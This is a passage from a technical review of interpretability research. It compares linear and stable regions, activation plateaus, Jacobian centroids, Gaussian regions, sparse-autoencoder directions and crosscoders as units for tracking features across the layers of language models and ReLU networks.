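Janiak and colleagues began with six hand-made pairs of prompts in Qwen2-0.5B, each differing only in the last token. One pair they labelled dissimilar was "The house at the end of the street was", followed by "very" or "in". The curves for dissimilar pairs had flat stretches separated by a sharp jump, and the difference in score between the two prompts' top predictions followed roughly the same pattern. The curves for similar pairs, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", were nearly straight. They conclude that similar prompts probably share a stable region, and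 that the regions correspond to differences in meaning.

The labels fit next-token predictions better than the meaning of the prompts. For example, one of the dissimilar pairs ends in "to call her" and "to call him", which mean nearly the same thing. But "her" can also begin a phrase such as "her mom", and the model's top predictions were "mom" and a full stop. The difference between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller in larger Qwen2 models, perhaps because they make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts.

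A straight curve is also ambiguous. Janiak and colleagues take it as a sign that two activations share a stable region, but they found nearly straight curves in untrained models too, which they conclude have no stable regions. Dividing by $d(1)$ hides the difference between these cases because it scales small and large output changes to the same height. To show that two prompts share a region, one also needs to check that $d(1)$ is small.

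For a larger test, they sampled 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books. They used two OLMo models (1 and 7 billion parameters) and three Qwen2 models (0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion). The median curve was sharper in larger models. It also sharpened during training, levelling off earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B. These pairs must be interpreted differently from the hand-made ones because only the last token's vector changes. At $\alpha=1$, the model has the last vector from $p_B$ but the earlier ones from $p_A$, so its output may differ from the output for $p_B$.

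A sharper median curve could mean that existing boundaries became steeper or that new ones appeared. Janiak and colleagues coloured two-dimensional slices, each passing through three activations, by how closely the output at each point matched the output at each activation. As OLMo-7B trained, a smooth blend of colours turned into solid patches with increasingly sharp edges. In some slices, patches also appear to split. In his forum comments (*All of Jett Janiak's Comments + Replies*), Janiak suggests that predictions within a region may become more alike because the model learns to correct errors, while regions may split because the model picks up subtler differences between prompts. These splits happen at one layer during training, so they aren't evidence that regions split from layer to layer.

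Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. They repeated the test after layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B. The curves still jumped near the middle but were smoother than after layer 1.

### Size compared with linear regions

Janiak and colleagues also counted how many gates changed sign between the two ends of a path in Qwen2-0.5B. They found hundreds or thousands of changes on paths that seemed to cross only one stable boundary. The count includes only the last layer's 4,864 gates and misses any gate that changed sign and then changed back, so they call it a weak lower bound on the number of linear-region boundaries the path crosses.

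This is only an indirect comparison of the sizes of stable and linear regions. The input to the last layer probably stays almost constant along the flat parts of a path and changes rapidly at the jump, so many of the gates may switch at the jump itself. The count would then measure how much the activations differ between two stable regions, not how many linear regions one stable region contains. Counting the gate changes in every layer at each of the 50 steps would separate these two quantities. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence about size is indirect.

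Stable regions don't have to consist of whole linear regions either. Take a network with one input $t$ and the output

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(20t-9)-\mathrm{ReLU}(20t-10).$$

The output is 0 up to $t=0.45$, rises steeply to 1 at $t=0.5$, and stays there. Two of the network's three linear regions are stable, and the third is the boundary between them. Adding neurons with tiny outgoing weights would cut the flat parts into many linear regions while leaving them almost perfectly flat. A linear region requires the output to change linearly but, unlike a stable region, doesn't limit how much it changes.

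Even so, single linear regions seem too small to carry a meaning in a language model. In the much smaller image classifiers discussed earlier, almost every test image was in its own region. Qwen2-0.5B has 24 layers, each with as many gates as the one layer Janiak and colleagues counted, and each token passes through all 24. If each prompt has its own gate pattern, the pattern only identifies the prompt. Stable regions can plausibly group prompts, but the grouping depends on how much change in the output one ignores.

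### Activation plateaus and feature directions

Researchers have more recently called the flat parts of these curves activation plateaus. Shinkle and Heimersheim reported in October 2025 that plateaus are more pronounced when more layers separate the perturbation from the measurement. This may explain why the curves were smoother after layer 7, since fewer layers remained to flatten them.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, examine the shape of a plateau. Theory predicts that a model that computes with features in superposition (more features than dimensions) must respond to those features while suppressing the interference between them. It should therefore be more sensitive to a change along one feature's direction than to a change of the same relative size along a mixture of two.

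To test this, they turned an activation $a$ towards a direction $d$ by an angle $\alpha$ without changing its length:

$$a(\alpha)=\cos(\alpha)\,a+\sin(\alpha)\,\lVert a\rVert\,\frac{d_\perp}{\lVert d_\perp\rVert}$$

Here $d_\perp$ is the part of $d$ perpendicular to $a$. They usually made this change after layer 2 and measured how far it moved the residual stream at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short prompts. The plateau ends at the smallest angle where the response passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the smaller of the two directions' maximum responses.

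They then repeated the test for mixtures of the two directions. At the edge of the plateau, let $u$ and $v$ be the amounts of each direction in the perturbation, each divided by the amount needed when using that direction alone. They fitted the curve

$$u^p+v^p=1.$$

If $p=2$, the curve is a circle, so the distance to the edge of the plateau is the same for any mixture of the two directions. If $p$ is larger, the curve bulges outwards, so the distance is greater for a mixture than for either direction alone. As $p$ grows, the curve approaches a square, where each direction has its own threshold, unaffected by the other.

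They tried several sources of directions. Contrastive directions are the average difference between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". MELBO searches for directions that have a large effect on later layers, and a sparse autoencoder supplied a third set of candidates. The controls were random directions, average differences between unrelated prompts, and principal components, along which the activations vary most. The results for Gemma-2-9B were:

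| Directions | Mean $p$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Differences between unrelated prompts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

The contrastive result comes from 318 pairs of directions for properties such as gender, wealth, natural language and programming language. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found the same result in five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B, and when they perturbed layers 5, 10 and 20. As they rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, $p$ fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. The evidence for MELBO is weaker, because its interval nearly reaches 2 and overlaps the controls' intervals.

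The effect is consistent but modest. With $p=2.3$, an equal mixture must go about 5 per cent further than either direction alone, compared with 41 per cent for a square. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true effect may be larger, because their directions only approximate the model's features. In a small artificial network with known features, $p$ was 3 to 3.4 along the true directions and 2.3 to 2.6 when the directions were moderately misaligned.

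They also give other explanations for plateaus. A model might have learned general robustness to small changes, or it might push unusual activations back towards the kind that real text produces, without tracking individual features. In preliminary experiments, they searched for directions with high $p$ and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features, so a high $p$ is not enough to identify a feature.

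If their interpretation is right, directions help determine the shape of a plateau, and regions and directions are less opposed than the debate over linear regions suggests. Plateaus also appear in Gemma-2-9B, which suggests that the earlier exception doesn't cover every Gemma model or every way of perturbing one. But the fitted curves use medians over 30 prompts, so they describe a typical plateau around an activation rather than the boundary of a single region that contains many prompts.

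### Following a stable region between layers

Grouping prompts by the model's output can't show that a stable region persists. Suppose two prompts differ only in the last token. Replacing the first prompt's last vector with the second's produces the second prompt's output, whether after layer 1 or layer 7. So $d(1)$ is the same at both layers, and so is any grouping of such prompts by similar output. This would also be true in an untrained model because, as with suffix patterns, the inputs stay together by construction.

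The path between the two activations can change from layer to layer. The straight line after layer 1 might cross a boundary that the straight line after layer 7 avoids, or the reverse. A useful test would be to interpolate between the same pairs of prompts at both layers and check whether pairs with a flat path at one layer also have one at the other. The test should compare this agreement with the agreement that remains after shuffling pairs with similar values of $d(1)$, since prompts with nearly identical outputs may have flat paths at both layers for that reason alone.

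Neither study does this. Janiak and colleagues compare the shapes of the curves after layers 1 and 7, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compare values of $p$ across layers. Either study could find the same shape at two layers even if the boundaries at those layers separated different prompts.

Such a test also has to account for depth. If the effect is measured at the end of the model, a perturbation after layer 7 passes through fewer layers than one after layer 1, so a boundary could seem to fade only because the remaining layers sharpen it less. Keeping the number of layers between perturbation and measurement constant would avoid this. In the 28-layer Qwen2-1.5B, for example, one could perturb after layer 1 and measure after layer 21, then perturb after layer 7 and measure after layer 27. But the stability of each region would then be judged by a different layer's activations, and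 a mismatch could come from the change of measuring point. Researchers would need to run the test both ways and see whether the same prompts stay together.

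## Comparing regions with other units tracked across layers

None of the experiments described so far shows that a linear region or a stable region has a counterpart with the same meaning at another layer. Researchers have also proposed three other units: centroids, which summarise the affine map around an input; Gaussian regions, which are clouds of similar activations; and directions in the residual stream. Of these, only directions have good evidence of matches between layers, and the share of directions that persists depends heavily on what counts as a match.

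### Centroids

The Jacobian of a network, or of any part of one, has a row for each output and a column for each input. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, add up its rows to get a single vector, the centroid:

$$\mu(x)=J(x)^\top\mathbf{1}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Each entry of the centroid gives the effect of a small change in the corresponding input on the sum of the outputs. The hypothesis is that features are linear directions among centroids, not among activations.

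The name comes from the geometry of a single ReLU layer. Each neuron outputs the larger of 0 and $w_i^\top x+b_i$, so the sum of the layer's outputs is the largest value of

$$\sum_i s_i\,(w_i^\top x+b_i)=\mu_s^\top x+\beta_s$$

over all lists $s$ of ones and zeros, where $\mu_s=\sum_i s_iw_i$ and $\beta_s=\sum_i s_ib_i$. The list that gives the maximum is the activation pattern at $x$. Since

$$\lVert x-\mu_s\rVert^2-\big(\lVert\mu_s\rVert^2+2\beta_s\big)=\lVert x\rVert^2-2\big(\mu_s^\top x+\beta_s\big),$$

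the same list also minimises the left-hand side. Each region therefore contains the points that are closest to its own $\mu_s$, after an adjustment that differs between regions. Because of that adjustment, a centroid can lie outside its region. The layer's Jacobian contains $w_i$ for each neuron that is on and a row of zeros for each neuron that is off, so its rows add up to $\mu_s$.

With several layers, the sum of the Jacobian's rows still summarises the local map, but the nearest-centroid rule works only one layer at a time. In the worked network, the slopes of the summed layer-2 activations with respect to the input are 0, 4, 12, −12, −4 and 0 from left to right, whereas a single nearest-centroid rule along a line would require them to increase.

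When an input crosses into a neighbouring region, its centroid changes by a vector perpendicular to the shared boundary. So if the centroids of successive regions lie on a line, the boundaries between those regions are parallel. Walker and colleagues trained a small network to tell the inside of a star from the outside. The network placed many roughly parallel boundaries along the star's edges, and the centroids of inputs along those edges formed lines. A direction among centroids can therefore describe a series of neighbouring regions.

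### Comparing centroids across depth

A centroid is in its map's input space. The centroids of all maps that start at the network's input are therefore in the same space, regardless of the layer where the maps end. In an ordinary ReLU network, maps that start at different layers have centroids in different spaces.

| Map | Centroid at $x=0.2$ | Centroid at $x=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Input to layer 1 | $2$ | $6$ |
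| Input to layer 2 | $4$ | $-4$ |
| Input to output | $4$ | $-4$ |
| Layer 1 to layer 2 | $(2,-2)$ | $(2,-2)$ |

The inputs 0.2 and 0.8 have identical activations at layer 2, but their centroids from the input to layer 2 are 4 and −4, because raising $x$ increases the layer-2 activation at 0.2 and lowers it at 0.8. No later layer can use this difference. The centroids from layer 1 to layer 2 are equal, because both inputs share a suffix region there. So whether the two inputs have the same centroid depends on where the map starts.

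As with affine maps, rescaling neurons can change the centroid of a map that ends at a hidden layer. On the region $(0.25,0.5)$, scaling the second neuron of layer 2 by 0.001 reduces the centroid of the input-to-layer-2 map from 12 to 4.008. Rescaling doesn't change the centroids of maps that end at the network's output.

Walker and colleagues come closest to tracking a feature across layers, using the image classifier Swin-B. They computed two centroids for a picture of an aircraft, one from the pixels to a hidden layer and one from the pixels to the output. The aircraft's windows were visible only in the second, so they concluded that windows are a feature of the later layers. This suggests at what depth a feature appears, but they didn't match a feature at one layer with a feature at another.

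### Results with centroids

The most informative experiment used Fashion-MNIST images in ten colours. Walker and colleagues varied the correlation between colour and clothing type across six levels and trained five convolutional networks at each. They then trained one linear probe (a linear classifier) to predict the colour from the activations entering the network's final two-layer classifier, and another to predict it from that classifier's centroids.

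The first probe could decode the colour even when it was random and therefore useless for the task, while the second could decode it only to the extent that it was relevant. A feature is supposed to be something the network uses, so this is an advantage of centroids.

Another experiment trained sparse autoencoders on the last MLP block of DINOv2, an image model that learns without labels. The autoencoders that learned from centroids gave better features for classifying new images than those that learned from activations, and more of their features were active on those images. Walker and colleagues also compared DINOv2's features with those of its successor, DINOv3. Most centroid features had a close match in the other model, while many activation features reached a cosine similarity of only about 0.4. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

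This compares two models, not two layers. It is also hard to interpret, because separately trained models don't normally share coordinates. A high cosine similarity might mean only that most centroids in both models share one large component.

In GPT2-Large, Walker and colleagues scored each neuron in the layer-31 MLP block by how much the block's centroid changed when they altered that neuron. Earlier researchers had found a neuron in this block that makes the model predict "an". On a prompt about picking an apple, this neuron scored at the 99.8th percentile, or roughly in the top ten of 5,120.

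Adding up the outputs is a strange choice for GPT-2, however. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the residual stream's entries, so changing only that mean doesn't affect the model's predictions. Subtracting the average from each neuron's outgoing weights would therefore leave every prediction the same but make all the block's centroids zero. This means the "an" neuron's score depends on a property of the weights that doesn't affect the model's predictions.

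The last experiment used Llama-3.1-8B. Walker and colleagues trained probes at layer 12 to distinguish likely from unlikely text, then used them to distinguish true from false statements. Probes based on centroids did better on the second task than probes based on activations. The researchers interpret this as evidence that centroids capture the act of producing a true statement. But the probes were trained to detect whether text is likely, so the result could also mean that centroids separate truth from likelihood less clearly than activations do.

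Computing centroids can also take much longer than the main text of their paper suggests. The main text gives an overhead of 10 to 15 per cent, which fits the DINO experiment (8.7 seconds against 7.8). For Llama, the appendix reports 2,329 seconds for centroids and 470 for activations, about five times as long.

### Must distinct features have different activation patterns?

Walker and colleagues support their hypothesis with a lemma about ReLU networks. They claim that a network can represent two sets of inputs as distinct features only if the inputs' activations form linear directions at some layer. They add that such directions are not sufficient, because a later layer might not use them. The second claim is correct, and the coloured images illustrate it.

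The proof of the first claim begins with the assertion that two sets must have different activation patterns if the network treats them differently. This is false, because one affine map can give different outputs for two inputs in the same region. In the worked network, the inputs 0.1 and 0.2 share a region but give outputs of 0.4 and 0.8, which fall on either side of a threshold at 0.6.

The next step also fails, because two sets can have different patterns without any neuron being on for all of one set and off for all of the other. For example, take two neurons that compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(y)$. The points $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ have patterns 11 and 00, while $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ have 10 and 01. The two pairs share no pattern, but each neuron is on for one point in each pair. Finally, the proof assumes that two sets separated by a hyperplane must lie along different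 directions, which is a stronger condition.

Part of the lemma's conclusion still holds, by a simpler argument that doesn't involve activation patterns. If a threshold on one output separates the two sets, their activations in the last hidden layer must be linearly separable, because the output is an affine function of that layer and the threshold corresponds to a hyperplane there.

The error matters for the hypothesis because a ReLU network's centroid is constant within each region. It is 4 at both 0.1 and 0.2, so centroids can't be used to tell apart points in the same region, even when the network's outputs differ. In a smooth network, centroids change gradually, but they still describe how the output responds to changes, not the output itself, so they may miss features that affect the output almost linearly.

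### Gaussian regions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide activation space according to where activations occur. They use a mixture of factor analysers, a statistical model that describes the data as overlapping clouds. For an activation $x$ in cloud $k$, the model is

$$x=\mu_k+W_kz+\varepsilon$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre of the cloud. (They call this a centroid too, but it is an average position and has nothing to do with the Jacobian.) The columns of $W_k$ are the main directions in which the cloud varies, $z$ holds the position along them, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. If a share $\pi_k$ of the activations comes from cloud $k$, the probability that $x$ belongs to it is

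$$R_k(x)=\frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(x\mid\mu_k,\,W_kW_k^\top+\Psi)}{\sum_j\pi_j\,\mathcal{N}(x\mid\mu_j,\,W_jW_j^\top+\Psi)}$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the density of a normal distribution with the given mean and covariance, and $\Psi$ is the covariance of the noise.

They fitted this model separately to layers 6 and 18 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 8 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B. Each fit used 100 million activations and 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 clouds, with ten directions per cloud. Some clouds were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, while others covered a broad theme, such as film genres. As the number of clouds increased, Gemma's became mostly narrow, but most of Llama's stayed broad even with 32,000.

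Several clouds often shared one concept. When an AI judge compared 670 clouds with their three nearest neighbours, 61 per cent shared a theme with at least one neighbour, and 20 per cent with all three. So even with this method, a single region may be too small a unit. Black and colleagues proposed groups of linear regions for the same reason.

Gaussian regions also helped to locate specific information. One benchmark tests whether changing part of an activation changes one property of a place, such as its continent, without changing others. On the continent task, Gaussian regions scored 85.7 per cent in Gemma and 81.6 in Llama, compared with 71.7 and 70.6 for sparse autoencoders. In Gemma, the region centres alone worked equally well for continents. But on a task about the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question, the score fell from 80 to 39 per cent without the directions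 inside the regions. Some information is therefore in an activation's position within its region.

Moving activations towards a cloud's centre also steered the models' text towards the cloud's theme. In most settings, this worked better than adding a sparse autoencoder direction, with median scores about twice as high in Gemma and a third higher in Llama. Layer 8 of Llama was an exception, and prompting the model beat both methods.

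These regions aren't linear regions or approximations to them. The method uses only the activations, not the thresholds or weights of later layers. A border lies where two clouds are equally probable, so its equation is quadratic unless the clouds have the same covariance. Suppose two equally common clouds on a line are both centred at 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The narrower cloud is more probable within 1.36 of the centre, and the wider one is more probable beyond that on both sides. The wider cloud's region therefore has two separate pieces, while an activation region is always convex. The network may also have thousands of thresholds inside a cloud and none at its border.

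Shafran and colleagues fit each layer independently and don't match clouds between layers. Matches between clouds should be easier to test than matches between activation patterns, because a few thousand clouds recur across many inputs. One could assign each held-out input to its most probable cloud at each layer, then apply the same overlap scores and shuffled baselines as for clusters of patterns.

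### Directions matched between layers

All layers of a transformer share the residual stream, so one can measure the angle between a direction at layer 10 and one at layer 11. This angle would have no meaning in an ordinary ReLU network, because its layers have no such shared space.

The directions usually come from a sparse autoencoder trained at each layer, which rebuilds the residual-stream vector $h$ from a list of mostly zero feature activations $f$:

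$$f=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of feature $i$. The function $\sigma$ is a ReLU or a similar function with a threshold.

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, match autoencoder features from two layers of Gemma-2-2B one to one. Their method looks for the pairing with the smallest total squared difference between the two autoencoders' weights. Because activation vectors get longer with depth, the method first multiplies each feature's direction by that feature's activation threshold, which makes the scales more comparable. They then use a language model to judge whether written descriptions of the paired features have the same meaning.

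Almost no pairs had the same meaning before layer 10, but the number rose after that. When Balagansky and colleagues started from layers 10, 12 and 20 and matched later layers directly, the similarity declined gradually but remained significant for about five layers. Chaining matches between neighbouring layers worked over short distances but drifted over longer ones. They suspect that the results were poor in early layers partly because the autoencoders for neighbouring layers there have very different numbers of active features.

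A one-to-one pairing gives every feature a partner, even if no suitable one exists, so the evidence of persistence comes from the language model's judgements, not from the pairing. Balagansky and colleagues also skipped a layer by translating its input features into their partners at the next layer, which did little damage after layer 10. But passing on a reconstruction of the earlier activations without any matching worked at least as well, so the experiment mainly shows that neighbouring layers are similar.

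Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared features by when they were active instead of by their directions. They ran 10 million tokens through GPT2-small and counted a feature as passed through if its activations had a correlation of at least 0.95 with those of some feature at the next layer. One feature for panic persisted from layer 0 to layer 5, but more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and this share rose to 80 per cent in the later layers.

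Balcells and colleagues tested whether some features seem to disappear because the next layer's autoencoder failed to learn them. They looked for the vanished features in the part of that layer's activations that the autoencoder could not reconstruct. They found no sign of them, and suggest that the features may have split or merged. They also found features that resembled combinations of earlier ones. For example, a layer-2 feature for Estonia was active almost only when two layer-1 features were active, one for places around the Baltic and one for names connected with Estonia.

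These relationships are correlations, and they were only weakly related to the effect of removing the earlier feature. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, tested causes more directly in Gemma-2-2B. For each feature, they found the most similar direction in each of three places: the previous residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. A feature with a close match only in the previous residual stream had probably passed through unchanged. If it also had a match in the attention or MLP output, the layer had probably processed it. A feature with a match only in the attention or MLP output was probably new.

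Removing the most similar active predecessor switched off the later feature more often than removing one chosen at random from the five most similar. This supports a causal link for at least some matches. The origins of features were unclear up to about layer 5. The share of features coming directly from the previous residual stream grew from about layer 16 onward, and new features from MLP layers became rarer after layer 18.

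In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted a feature as persistent if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.3 with that of a feature at the next layer. This threshold is about three times the average for random pairs of features, but it allows the two directions to be as much as 73 degrees apart.

| Study | Model | What counts as a match | Result |
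|---|---|---|---|
| Balcells and colleagues | GPT2-small | Correlation of activations of at least 0.95 | More than half of features appear or disappear at each layer, and 80% in later layers |
| Cho and colleagues | GPT2-small | Cosine similarity of at least 0.3 | 13% persist from layer 0 to 1, 84% from layer 1 to 2, and 60–70% later |
| Cho and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Cosine similarity of at least 0.3 | 17% persist from layer 0 to 1, 48% from layer 1 to 2, and over 95% later |
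| Balagansky and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | A one-to-one partner with the same described meaning | Almost none before layer 10, more afterwards |

The first two rows describe the same model and the same autoencoders. Whether most features in its later layers vanish or persist depends on the criterion. The results for Gemma's early layers also disagree. From layer 2 onwards, most features have a similar direction at the next layer, but almost none have a partner with the same described meaning before layer 10.

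Cho and colleagues also compared the 50 main directions of each layer's dictionary, as a set, with those of the next layer. An alignment of 1 means that the two sets span the same space. From layer 5 on, alignment averaged 0.92 in GPT2-small and 0.51 in Gemma. By this measure, GPT2-small changes less between layers than Gemma, but by the share of persistent features it changes more. A persistence rate is therefore hard to interpret without its criterion and baseline.

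Matching features only between neighbouring layers can also miss a feature that returns, because it looks like one feature disappearing and an unrelated one appearing later. *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) reports that features learned at early layers are highly active there, become less active in the middle of the model and partly reappear near the output. It interprets this as the model hiding early information about words during its computation and restoring it for the final prediction.

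### One dictionary for several layers

Instead of matching separate dictionaries, one can train a single dictionary on many layers. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, call this a crosscoder. Each feature has one activation for the whole model but a separate direction at each layer:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W^\ell_{\text{enc}}h_\ell+b_{\text{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat h_\ell=W^\ell_{\text{dec}}f+b^\ell_{\text{dec}}$$

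Matching by angle treats a feature as the same across layers only if its direction stays the same, while a crosscoder requires only that one activation value helps to rebuild several layers on the same inputs.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer language model. Most features peaked at one layer, but many remained substantial across most of the model. Their directions were more stable than chance would predict but still drifted, even between layers where the feature stayed strong. One feature persisted throughout the model while its direction changed rapidly, so matching features by angle would lose track of it. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

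A crosscoder can't show that a feature has different activations at two layers, because it allows only one activation per feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes causal crosscoders, which read only the current and earlier layers, from acausal ones, which can read any layer. In an acausal crosscoder, information from layer 12 can make a feature seem active at layer 3, so this type is a poor tool for finding where a feature first appears.

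Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, found that crosscoder features depend on fewer layers than their weights suggest. They trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four language models. For each feature, they set one layer's activations to zero at a time and measured the average relative change $S_\ell$ in the feature's activation. Their measure of functional coherence is

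$$\frac{\sum_\ell S_\ell}{\max_\ell S_\ell}$$

which runs from 1, if only one layer matters, to 8, if all matter equally. If removing one layer changes a feature by 80 per cent and removing any other changes it by 10, the result is 1.9. Judged by the size of their weights, features in Pythia-410M covered more than seven layers on average, but their functional coherence was about 2.

Demou and colleagues tried to spread features over more layers by making the layers share parameters and randomly hiding some layers during training. Together, the two changes roughly doubled functional coherence. An AI judge also found many more features with a shared meaning, such as 3,319 instead of 405 in Gemma-2-2B. However, sharing parameters without hiding layers gave the best text classification, even though it didn't raise coherence. The improvement in classification therefore didn't come from features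 depending on more layers.

Low functional coherence also doesn't show that a feature fails to persist, because it measures which layers the crosscoder reads the feature from, and the feature may be present in others. If eight layers contain the same information, the crosscoder can read one and reconstruct the rest. Lindsey and colleagues designed a type of crosscoder in which every feature reads a single layer and writes to all later ones. Conversely, hiding layers during training favors features that read several layers, so the higher coherence is partly a result of the training method.

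### How much depends on the autoencoder

All of these matches compare features learned by autoencoders, so they also contain the autoencoders' errors. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) describes one such problem. If two autoencoders trained at the same layer learn different features, some features will seem to vanish between layers even if the model keeps them. Matching two autoencoders trained at the same layer with different random seeds would be a useful control, because their match rate would show how much apparent change comes from training alone.

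The role of a feature can also depend on how researchers trained the autoencoder. Cho and colleagues studied features that respond to a single word and its variants, which are the easiest to compare. Removing such a feature significantly lowered the model's score for that word in 178 of 208 combinations of layer, model and autoencoder. But with the LlamaScope family of autoencoders, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96 to 98 per cent of the time. Features from two other families were harder to replace in token-matched comparisons on the same base model. Whether a match between layers holds could therefore depend on which family of autoencoders produced the features.

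Another complaint is that many active features don't seem relevant to the text. Shafran and colleagues split 50 activations into parts and measured how much of each reconstruction came from parts with an understandable connection to the context. The average was 0.29 for sparse autoencoders and 0.96 for Gaussian regions. This gap probably overstates the difference, because the two methods were tested differently. An AI judge compared each autoencoder feature's existing description with the text, while students judged the position inside a Gaussian region by whether the nearest examples shared a concept that distant ones lacked.

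### Choosing a unit

Directions are the best unit for tracing a feature through a transformer, provided one tests matches by both angle and activity and checks that removing the earlier feature affects the later one. The other units suit different questions.

| Question | Unit | Space | Evidence of a match between layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| On which inputs does a ReLU network apply exactly the same affine map? | Linear region | The input space or one layer's activation space | Prefix and suffix regions are linked by construction, which isn't evidence of a shared meaning |
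| How far can an activation move before the output changes noticeably? | Stable region | The residual stream at one layer | Not tested for individual regions |
| Does this part of the network respond differently to inputs with some property? | Centroid | The space where the part starts | Comparable for maps with the same start, but not matched as features |
| What kinds of activation occur at this layer, and how do they vary? | Gaussian region | The residual stream at one layer | Not tested |
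| Where did this feature come from, and does it continue at the next layer? | Sparse autoencoder direction | The residual stream, with a separate dictionary for each layer | Good for some features, but the share depends on the criterion and the autoencoder |
| Which activity do several layers have in common, even if its direction changes? | Crosscoder feature | Several layers at once, with a direction for each | Built into the method, so it needs a check on separate layers |
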